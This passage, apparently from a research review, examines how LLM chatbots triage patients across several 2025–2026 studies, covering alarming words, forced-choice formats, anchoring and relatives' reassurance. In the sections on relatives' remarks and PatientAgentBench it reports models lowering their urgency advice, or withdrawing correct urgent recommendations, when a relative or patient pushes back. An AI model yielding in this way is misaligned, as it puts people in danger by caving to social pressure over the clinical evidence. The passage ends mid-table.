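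The form of a model's reply also affected triage. Linzmayer and colleagues compared asking each model to pick one of the four levels with letting it answer the patient freely while another model judged how urgent the answer sounded. Every model under-triaged more often when it answered freely. The rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 8.5% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4. A typical reply to a patient in danger began by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later. Over-triage also fell, so the less urgent replies helped people with minor complaints.

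Linzmayer and colleagues did not vary the patients' tone, so their results do not show whether the newer models would give the same answer if a patient sounded calmer or more frightened. The reasoning behind the earlier regression suggests that a model that interprets the facts more accurately should rely less on tone. But high accuracy on unedited messages is weak evidence of this, because GPT-4o also did slightly better than the physicians until the wording changed.

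## Alarming words, textbook emergencies and reassurance from relatives

Patients can use alarming words even when they write calmly. "I nicked my finger and there was some bleeding" includes the word "bleeding", although the cut needs only a plaster. A patient who writes "I've been wheezing since last night and the inhaler only half helps" may be close to respiratory failure but uses no such word. A model that relies on alarming words will over-triage the cut and under-triage the asthma. Researchers have reported both errors in medicine, but the evidence that these words cause them is uneven.

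### Bleeding, pain and head injuries in Korean emergency departments

The best-known report of the first error is *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,057 recorded conversations between triage nurses and patients at three South Korean university hospitals. The nurses had given each patient a level on a five-level Korean scale, numbered like ESI. The study excluded patients at levels 1 and 2 because asking them for consent could have delayed their treatment. The models had to separate level 3, which the researchers counted as urgent (761 patients), from levels 4 and 5 (296 patients). The models received only the transcripts, which included a patient's pulse or blood pressure only if somebody had mentioned it.

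The three most accurate models, all now old, were Gemini 2.5 Flash (73.8%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.0%) and GPT-4.1 (70.6%). These scores are modest, since calling every patient urgent would have been right 72.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing that, labelling 91% of the urgent patients and 77% of the others as urgent.

Lee and colleagues then read the 62 conversations in which these three models all gave the same wrong answer. The models over-triaged 26 patients, 13 of whom had minor injuries and mentioned pain or bleeding. They tended to rate head injuries as urgent, however mild, as well as nosebleeds and bladder infections with some blood in the urine. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to words such as "pain", "bleeding" and "head injury".

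That is plausible, but it comes from reading failures, not from a controlled edit. Nobody removed the word "bleeding" from a conversation to see whether the answer changed, or counted how many patients who mentioned bleeding got the right level. Almost everyone with a minor injury mentions pain or blood, so these words would appear in the errors whatever the cause. Injuries made up 52% of all non-urgent patients, so 13 injuries among 26 errors is about what chance would produce. The review also covered only a small part of the over-triage, since Gemini 2.5 Pro alone called about 227 non-urgent patients urgent.

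There can also be a good reason to rank a head injury highly. Suppose that missing a dangerous case costs 20 times as much as a needless urgent visit, and let *p* be the chance that the case is dangerous. Calling it urgent is the cheaper choice on average whenever

20*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If 6% of the people who report a head injury have a dangerous one, and the model cannot tell which, it should call them all urgent and will be wrong about 94% of them. The nurse could look at the wound, and the models could not.

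A second part of the experiment supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues gave the models a longer prompt that included three worked examples and told them to avoid under-triage when unsure. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 89% of urgent patients, up from 68%, but correctly classified 33% of non-urgent patients, down from 89%. Its accuracy barely changed. Much of the over-triage in these conversations may therefore depend on how cautious the prompt makes a model, and the words may matter less than the error review suggests.

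In three of the 36 under-triage cases, the error was really the nurse's. Another 12 patients had been referred by a clinic or another hospital, and the conversation did not include the reason for the referral. Lee and colleagues attribute some of the remaining cases to patients playing down their symptoms, but they give no count.

### Emergencies without the usual signs

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team of mostly New York doctors, began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes 30 cases, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. The team tested each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined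 four changes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, a remark from friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, and an obstacle to getting care.

This produced 960 responses. In each one, ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four levels of care: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half, the borderline cases, had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

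For the emergencies with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. This figure drew wide press coverage, but the 64 responses cover only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, in 5 of 32.

In the peer-review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer raised this problem and added that 960 responses overstates the number of tests, since the 16 conditions rarely changed the answer. The researchers had already tried four textbook emergencies by then: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither number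 is an estimate of how often the product misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers happened to choose.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient could blow out air at only 62% of their personal best, and the carbon dioxide in their blood was slightly raised. A person breathing fast should have less carbon dioxide than usual, so a raised level suggests that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often identified these warning signs but discounted them because the patient lacked the familiar signs of a severe attack. The patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining the neck muscles to breathe.

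A model that matched cases to well-known descriptions of disease would do this. It would recognise a drooping face or a sudden tearing chest pain every time, and miss an illness that had not yet reached the stage textbooks describe. Perfect scores on textbook emergencies are therefore weak evidence that a model understands severity, but they don't show that it lacks this understanding, since a good doctor would also get them all right.

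*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, which gave 15 models 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Their explanations for these errors often acknowledged that the patient was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but justified a lower level because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent, or lacked some other "canonical emergency marker". The models reported high confidence in all 23 errors.

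Such errors were rare in that test, though, where 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more, which may be a sign of general caution.

### Minor cases that resemble emergencies

ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 65% of its responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home. The published tables show which complaints accounted for this. Each case below had 32 responses. The figures for palpitations and chest pain come from subtracting the other cases from the totals.

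| Complaint | Correct advice | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult | Monitor at home | 31 |
| Sudden weakness on one side of the face (Bell's palsy) | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 22 |
| Harmless palpitations | Monitor at home | 20 |
| Blood in the urine after exercise | Monitor at home | 19 |
| Sore throat with mild fever | Monitor at home | 13 |
| New chest pain on exertion | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 2 |

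Alarming words cannot explain the whole table. The top two rows fit the idea, because blood frightens people and Bell's palsy looks like a stroke. But chest pain is among the most frightening complaints in medicine, and ChatGPT Health answered it correctly in 30 of 32 responses. It did about equally badly on palpitations and blood in the urine. The cases also differ in much more than vocabulary, and some doctors would probably want to see the young adult with rectal bleeding anyway.

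Measurements greatly reduced over-triage of minor cases. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health only symptoms and history, it over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 95% of responses. With vital signs, examination findings or test results, the rate fell to 34%, as the regression described earlier would predict. The added data did not help with the two emergencies. ChatGPT Health got all 16 responses right for the patient with ketoacidosis when given only the symptoms, but missed the emergency in 5 of 16 when also given laboratory results, some of which were normal or only mildly abnormal.

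### The dispute over forced choices

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model, according to Pulse Today, a British magazine for general practitioners. Three researchers in Sydney, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, argued that the study's prompt format, rather than the models' ability, had produced the failures. The prompt required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

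Their first experiment seemed to support their view. They wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in ordinary prose, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

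A second experiment went the other way. In the revised version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 original vignettes through six models. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. The last column of the table below covers the four vignettes on asthma and ketoacidosis, with 48 responses in each row.

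| Description | Answer | Acceptable answers, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now gave the worst results, and under-triage rose with free text, as it had in *AcuityBench*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage and changed "not" in the title to "not only".

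Part of the 50% comes from how the answers were scored. Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency had told the patient to get care the same day, which two language models acting as judges classified as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. In a real conversation the patient could report back, but the test allowed only one message and one reply, so the scores could not reflect that. Whether same-day care is soon enough depends on the illness, and a patient whose breathing is failing might reasonably take that advice to mean they could wait until after work.

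The format made less difference in a psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues. When they repeated the test without the four lettered options and asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead, the models recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% before.

After this exchange, the 52% figure can't be taken as a rate for chatbots in general. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, so the figure may still be right for that product in January 2026 and those two illnesses. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a result in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged only 12.5% of the emergencies in the same vignettes.

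The asthma finding held up better than the ketoacidosis finding. All 8 errors were among the models' 12 responses to the vignette that described the asthma patient by symptoms alone. In the first experiment, all five models recognised the asthma emergency every time when the patient's message was short, but only about half the time when it was longer and more detailed. The models may have treated the extra details as reassuring, although nobody tested which details mattered. The failure on ketoacidosis did not recur in any of the six models with the original prompt. Neither side disputes the perfect scores on textbook emergencies.

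### Reassurance from relatives

The remarks from friends and relatives are the closest thing in these studies to a test of a surface cue, because each vignette appeared both with and without the remark. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a smaller ratio,

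(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5,

because the published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for some vignettes being easier to shift than others. Either way, the remarks clearly changed the advice.

The direction of the shifts is less clear. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which the abstract quoted in the researchers' response to the reviewers describes as most of them. The 40 include 8 shifts that happened without any remark. If relatives' reassurance worked simply by making a case sound milder, nearly all of the shifts should have been towards less urgent care. Most borderline answers also stayed within the two acceptable levels, so a shift was usually a sign of instability rather than an error. For urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, the remarks had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged these cases in 13% of responses with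 a remark and 18% of responses without one.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' data contain a more worrying result, which has had less attention. They took the asthma and ketoacidosis patients described by symptoms alone and ran all 16 original conditions on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so as follows:

| Patient | Without a remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|
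| Asthma attack | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The remark did not change the symptoms described. A relative who has watched the patient may know something useful, but an opinion that the illness is minor should not outweigh signs of ketoacidosis in someone with type 1 diabetes. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 32 responses about two patients. These responses are still better evidence of reliance on a surface cue than anything in the Korean error review, because the paired prompts differed only in the remark.

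### Crisis messages and suicidal thoughts

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner reading "Help is available", with a link to the American crisis line 988. In one of the original vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the vignette added normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests don't show whether a patient is at risk of suicide, so this looks like a clear failure.

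Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the test to seven patients, each with and without the added data. In one of the new cases the effect reversed, and the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 with the data and 7 times without it. In 10 of the 14 vignettes the banner never appeared. The added data therefore did not consistently suppress the banner, and nobody has identified what triggers it.

The researchers also call the pattern inverted, because the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The counts support this only weakly. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when they had a method in mind and 23 of 96 when they did not, and all 23 came from a single patient. The evidence that the banner appears inconsistently is stronger, and that is a serious problem in a safety feature. This is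 weaker evidence about triage, because the banner is separate from the model's reply and the recommended level of care in the original vignette was the same with and without the laboratory results.

### Words, knowledge and unasked questions

When a model misses an emergency that lacks the usual alarming words, reliance on those words is one possible explanation. Two others are at least as common, and they call for different remedies.

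The model may lack a medical fact or fail to apply it. In several of the ketoacidosis errors, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Different wording would not have helped, because the model had already interpreted the symptoms correctly and erred on the rule that even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. It did not simply lack this knowledge, since it sent the same patient to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses.

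The decisive fact may also be missing from the conversation. No model could have used the reason for the Korean patients' referrals unless someone supplied it. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public asked a chatbot about medical scenarios. The chatbots gave accurate advice on their own, but accuracy dropped sharply when people supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misread the reply. The chatbots also contributed by focusing on a single term or responding inconsistently to similar symptoms.

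A small experiment can separate the three explanations. A researcher rewrites a missed emergency with a more familiar phrase for the same symptom. If the answer becomes correct, the model was relying on the wording. If it stays wrong, the researcher adds the medical rule to the prompt, and a correct answer then points to missing knowledge. If the answer changes only after the patient supplies a new fact, the model should have asked for it. None of these studies ran the full sequence on the same cases, so the share of missed emergencies due to each explanation is unknown.

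### Agents that do not ask

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on unasked questions. The team at Amazon built 1,200 scenarios in which one language model plays a patient and another acts as a health assistant. The assistant can see the patient's record and use 15 tools, for example to book appointments or request refills, but it has to learn the background to the visit through a conversation of up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with 3 as a pass.

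Triage separated the ten assistants more than any other quality. Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 88% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36% and the two weakest models in 32%. Even the weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The failures involved patients whose urgency was less obvious, especially when they had asked for something administrative. If a patient with several medicines and worsening symptoms asked only for a refill, the assistant often arranged it without asking any clinical questions. The better assistants asked two or three questions first and connected the answers to the patient's other illnesses and medicines.

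These pass rates measure how well an assistant carried out the assessment, including whether it asked enough questions, so an assistant can fail and still send the patient to the right place. The two judges were also among the assistants tested, which could bias the results in their favour. Clinicians scored 75 of the conversations as well. The judges' triage scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 84% of the time and about half a point lower on average, so the judges were, if anything, too strict.

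Triage scores also depended on the patient's manner and were lowest with sceptical, stoic and terse patients. GPT-5.5's average varied by 0.79 points between personalities, more than any other model's. The weakest assistants sometimes correctly recommended urgent care, then withdrew the recommendation when the patient objected, much as the relatives' remarks swayed Claude Opus 4.6.

The stoic patient plays symptoms down and the terse one says little, so the assistant gets fewer facts as well as a calmer tone. This result may therefore not be an effect of tone alone, unlike those from rewritten messages. Vatanparvar and colleagues did not separate the effect of tone from that of missing facts, which would require patients who disclose the same symptoms at the same point in the conversation and differ only in how they describe them.

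## The first complaint and the evidence that follows

Patients usually name one complaint first and then give the details that change its meaning. A patient may say "My stomach hurts" before she mentions a missed period, and the nurse may take her pulse later still. If a model chooses a triage level from the opening words and gives later facts little weight, it is using position as a surface cue. To test for this, researchers need to compare how well models do when they get all the facts at once with how well they do when the facts arrive over several turns.

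### Accuracy on finished records

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Each record listed the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Emergency physicians had assigned the ESI levels when the patients arrived. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the physicians, with a QWK of 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.402. (The paper's abstract attributes the 0.467 to Claude, but its results table attributes it to DeepSeek.) GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode came last at 0.176. All seven models tended to over-triage.

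The models also had to choose a clinic for each patient, and they recognised the affected organ much better than the severity. Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 0.87 for the eye clinic but only 0.19 for the shock room.

Children are harder to rank. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, paired up 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California and asked GPT-5-mini which child in each pair was sicker. It chose correctly in 73% of pairs. Its accuracy was 96% when one child was at level 1 and the other at level 5, but only 65% on pairs from levels 3 and 4, which made up half of the total. It also tended to pick the younger child. It was right 89% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only 52% when the adolescent was sicker. Clinicians also tend to rate younger children as sicker, so the levels used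 as the answer key already contain this bias, but the model's bias was stronger.

The 73% may be a little too high because the notes came from clinicians who saw the children after triage, though Narang and colleagues kept only the sections closest to what a triage nurse would know.

Nurses make many errors too. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care each patient went on to receive. They judged 32.2% of the levels wrong, with 28.9% of patients over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged. Only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention had been given level 1 or 2. This is a strict test, since a nurse cannot foresee everything that happens later. The errors also limit what the other studies can show, because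 a model that agreed perfectly with the recorded levels would repeat the errors in them.

QWK scores from different samples are hard to compare as well. In Sax and colleagues' hospitals, 61% of patients were at level 3 and fewer than 1% were at level 1. With that mix, the squared distance between two levels drawn at random averages 0.86. In a sample with equal numbers at all five levels, it averages 4. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.5 and it uses each level as often as the nurses do. Its QWK is then

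1 − 0.5 / 0.86 ≈ 0.42 in the hospitals, and 1 − 0.5 / 4 ≈ 0.88 in the balanced sample.

The errors are equally large in both cases. The experiment described next used a nearly balanced sample, so its higher scores on full records do not mean its models were better than those tested in Greece.

### The same patients in conversation

In September 2026, Srirag and colleagues at the University of New South Wales tested how models triage during a conversation. They used language models to turn each of 425 American emergency records into a conversation of about 20 turns between a nurse and a patient. Two clinicians with more than 20 years of emergency experience between them wrote another 50 conversations.

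Six models then assigned an ESI level at five checkpoints. The first prompt contained only the opening four turns, which include the chief complaint. The later prompts also included a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns, respectively. Each checkpoint used a fresh prompt without the model's earlier answers. The table gives the QWK scores.

| Model | Full record | Simulated: first four turns | Simulated: all turns | Clinician-written: first four turns | Clinician-written: all turns |
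|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

Every model did much worse on the simulated conversations than on the full records. More surprisingly, none did clearly better after reading the whole conversation than after reading four turns, and the two Qwen models did clearly worse. The clinician-written conversations show no clear gain either, but there are only 50 of them, too few to rule one out. Claude's score on them rose by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.24.

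The models put most patients at level 2 or 3, whatever the recorded level. They therefore under-triaged the sickest patients and over-triaged many of the least sick. On the simulated conversations, they agreed with one another (average QWK about 0.7) far more than with the recorded levels, so a vote among them would probably not help.

### Removing, moving and shuffling turns

A flat score does not show which part of the conversation a model uses, so Srirag and colleagues edited the simulated conversations and reran the models. The table gives the range of changes in QWK across the six models.

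| Edit | At the first checkpoint | With the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the opening four turns | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Move the opening four turns to the end | Same as deleting them | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Shuffle the turns | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Delete some of the later turns | Prompt unchanged | −0.02 to +0.01 |

Deleting later turns made almost no difference to the final score. Shifts of 0.02 are noise, because GPT-5.5's score moved by that much at the first checkpoint, where these deletions had not changed its prompt. Deleting the opening worsened scores more, especially early on. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning they fix on it and adjust too little afterwards.

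The edits support part of this conclusion. The chief complaint carries most of the information that the models use, and the later turns add little to their accuracy. But the models seem to respond to what the complaint says wherever it appears, and there is hardly any evidence that it gains weight by coming first. If it did, moving it to the end should have changed the final scores, but no model's score changed by more than about 0.03. Shuffling all the turns had just as little effect once the model could see all of them.

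Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma lost 0.02 or less even when the opening complaint was deleted and everything else was kept. The later turns often refer back to the complaint, and all six models could reconstruct it fairly well from those turns alone. Deleting almost any part of a conversation that repeats itself can have little effect, so deletion is an imprecise test of how much a model relies on that part.

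QWK could also stay the same even if a model moved 40 patients up a level and 40 others down, so counting the patients whose level changed would be a better measure of anchoring. A cleaner test of position, which Srirag and colleagues did not try, would use patients with two complaints, such as chest tightness and a sore ankle, and change only which one they mention first.

### Evidence that the models read but did not use

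The later turns contain useful evidence, and models can find it. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list the warning signs mentioned after the opening. In the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for a level 1 patient and 1.8 for a level 5 patient. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8.

To see whether such evidence moved the models towards the right answer, the researchers measured the *surprisal* of the recorded level. If a model gives that level a probability *p*, its surprisal is

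*S* = −ln *p*,

measured in units called nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a lower number is better. They could calculate this only for the four open-weight models. Between the first checkpoint and the last, average surprisal on the simulated conversations rose by between 0.74 nats (Qwen-3.5-9B) and 1.82 nats (Gemma-4-31B). A rise of 0.74 is equivalent to halving the probability of the recorded level, and a rise of 1.82 to cutting it to about a sixth.

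Srirag and colleagues interpret this as a failure to integrate evidence, in which the models extract the facts but their judgement moves in the wrong direction. A less dramatic explanation for much of the rise is that the models became more confident without changing their answers. For example, suppose a model picks the right level for half of its patients, and gives the right level a probability of 0.9 when it is correct and 0.1 when it is wrong. Its average surprisal is 1.20 nats. If it then becomes more confident in the same answers, so that those probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, its average surprisal rises to 2.31 nats.

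The figures fit this explanation fairly well. In the simulated conversations, Gemma-4-31B had the best QWK but also the worst surprisal, which rose from 8.45 to 10.27. A model that gave every level a probability of 0.2 would have scored 1.61. Growing overconfidence is still a serious fault in a triage system, particularly if staff use the model's confidence to decide which cases to check. It is different from being misled by the evidence, though the falling QWK of the two Qwen models suggests that they were also misled to some extent. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose in three of the four models and fell in the smaller Gemma.

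The researchers also did not show one model noticing a warning sign and then ignoring it, because the warning signs came from Claude and GPT-5.5 and the surprisal figures came from the other four models.

### Whether the simulated conversations are to blame

The models could also have failed because the conversations were poor evidence. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced 375 of the 425 conversations. One language model plays the nurse and another plays the patient. The patient model is given the chief complaint, the pain level and a personality, but not the other symptoms that go with the complaint. When the nurse asks about fever or vomiting, the patient model may have to invent a symptom, which may not fit the recorded level. A triage model that took that symptom into account would have good reason to choose a different level. The simulated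 level 5 patients, who should be the least sick, had more than twice as many warning signs as those in the clinicians' versions.

The conversations can also leave out facts that the record contains. The simulated nurse has to ask for each vital sign, and even the nurses told to follow the guidelines strictly averaged fewer than three such checks per patient. Missing measurements probably explain some of the drop from the full record. An emergency clinician reviewed 50 TriageSim conversations and largely agreed with the warning signs that the simulated nurse had noted, so the conversations are medically coherent, but they can still lack the facts that determine the triage level.

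The other 50 simulated conversations have a firmer basis because they come from a system, described in *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), that ties everything the patient discloses to an entry in the record. Zhu and colleagues gave the disclosed facts to a simple statistical classifier, round by round. By the tenth round, it predicted the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always naming the most common level. The patient's answers are therefore informative, although part of the gain comes from the chief complaint.

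Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and agreed closely with the recorded levels, which is the best reply to the objection. If the text had been too thin or misleading to support the right level, they should have struggled as well.

### When to stop listening

At each checkpoint, the clinicians could also wait for more of the conversation instead of committing to a level, and Srirag and colleagues gave the models the same choice. The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, but by the halfway checkpoint the models had committed in 68% to 89% of all 425 simulated conversations.

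On the 50 shared conversations, the best model at the point of commitment was Gemma-4-31B, with a QWK of 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, Claude 0.215, and the two smallest models about zero. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 according to the paper's results table. (The abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929, which leaves out the best of them.)

The clinicians' scores are remarkably high. In a balanced sample, a reader would get roughly 0.943 by being one level off for one patient in four and exactly right for the rest. The nurse who scored 0.943 had one year in emergency care, and the doctor who scored lowest had three months. Nurses in practice do considerably worse, as noted earlier. The three clinicians could not see the recorded levels or one another's answers, but they became co-authors of the paper, so repeating the comparison with outside clinicians would be useful. Even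 if the three clinicians' true agreement were much lower, it would still be far above the models'.

Studies of diagnosis give some support to the idea that models score poorly because they answer too early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), Fang and colleagues revealed cases to models piece by piece and found that holding back the question until the end restored accuracy to nearly what it was when the models saw everything at once. When models revised an answer, they corrected an error up to 10.6 times as often as they introduced one. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models that had stopped too early with a wrong diagnosis ranked the correct one first in 49% to 78% of those cases once they had received enough evidence.

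So models can use late evidence, at least in diagnosis. *ROUNDS* (2026), which reuses Fang and colleagues' cases, reports that most of them began as exam questions. Exam questions contain few irrelevant details. Triage conversations contain more, and the answer is a triage level that may depend on how many tests the patient is expected to need.

Answering too early cannot explain the triage results, however. In the main experiment the models had to give a level at every checkpoint, including the first, when a sensible nurse would have kept asking questions. The early scores are therefore a little unfair. But each checkpoint used a fresh prompt, so an early answer could not affect the last one, and the models still scored only 0.33 to 0.46 when given the whole simulated conversation.

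More deliberation did not help either. Srirag and colleagues tried switching on the models' built-in reasoning, telling them to plan before answering, and taking the majority of five answers. These methods produced a few small gains at earlier checkpoints, but with the full conversation, the plain prompt beat all three for all six models, on both the simulated and the clinician-written conversations. Claude's score on the simulated set fell from 0.346 to 0.289 with reasoning on. Invented symptoms would not explain the lower scores on the clinician-written conversations, though reasoning about them might lead a model away from the recorded level in the simulated ones.

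Gathering facts and weighing them also appear to be separate abilities. When Zhu and colleagues had eleven models interview the same simulated patients, GLM-4.7-Flash drew out the most facts, 68% of those available in ten rounds. Claude Fable 5 drew out 64% but was the best at assigning a triage level to a finished conversation.

### Anchoring in physicians

Physicians also seem to lean on the first thing they learn about a patient. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits to veterans' emergency departments in the United States by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Worsening heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a blood clot in the lung, which needs different treatment. Before the physician sees the patient, a triage nurse records a reason for the visit. Usually this was just "shortness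 of breath" or similar, but in 4.1% of visits it mentioned heart failure.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it did not. When they did test, they tested 15.5 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. They found a clot during the visit in 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% of those without it. Within 30 days, however, the share of patients found to have a clot was about the same, at 1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without. Clots were apparently just as common in both groups, and physicians were slower to find them when the note suggested another explanation.

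This study was observational and did not compare two versions of the same visit, as the ChatGPT Health study did with relatives' reassurance. Nurses mentioned heart failure more often when patients had had it longer and showed fewer signs of a clot, and the records may not capture everything the physicians saw, such as swollen legs. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart again" may also have told the physician. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed with two critics that controlled experiments would be useful.

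The word "anchoring" also has more than one meaning. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that, in the strict sense, even a random number can pull a person's estimate towards it. A chief complaint or a history of heart failure is relevant, so a physician or a model should give it some weight. The mistake is adjusting too little when new facts arrive, and to show that, a researcher has to know how much adjustment the facts deserve. Ly and colleagues could use the later diagnoses for this. Srirag and colleagues had the recorded levels and three clinicians, who spent about a minute and a half reading each conversation, with no waiting room to clear and no downside to asking for more.

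## Labels and descriptions in a patient's record

In the heart-failure study, a triage nurse wrote the words that seemed to slow the physicians. Staff also write much of what a triage model reads. They may note that a patient lives alone, comes in every month, has a psychiatric history or "claims" to be in pain, and the record usually includes the patient's age and sex. These descriptions persist because staff copy old notes into new ones, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out.

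The program that prepares the prompt inserts a label as ordinary text beside the symptoms and vital signs, and the model reads everything together before assigning a triage level.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a label is added. Under the invariance condition, a label is a surface cue only if it adds no information about the true priority once the other facts are known. The average income of a patient's neighbourhood adds almost nothing to a pulse and a list of symptoms. A hospital discharge ten days ago is informative because the new illness may be a complication. Whether a psychiatric history is informative depends on the complaint. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over which labels are surface cues.

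### A sentence about the patient's life

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 topics that supposedly should not affect an ESI level directly. ChatGPT suggested many of them and drafted two sentences for each, a "positive" one expected to make the patient seem less urgent and a "negative" one expected to do the opposite. Four of the topics show the range:

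| Topic | Positive sentence | Negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income | High median income | Low incomes and few opportunities |
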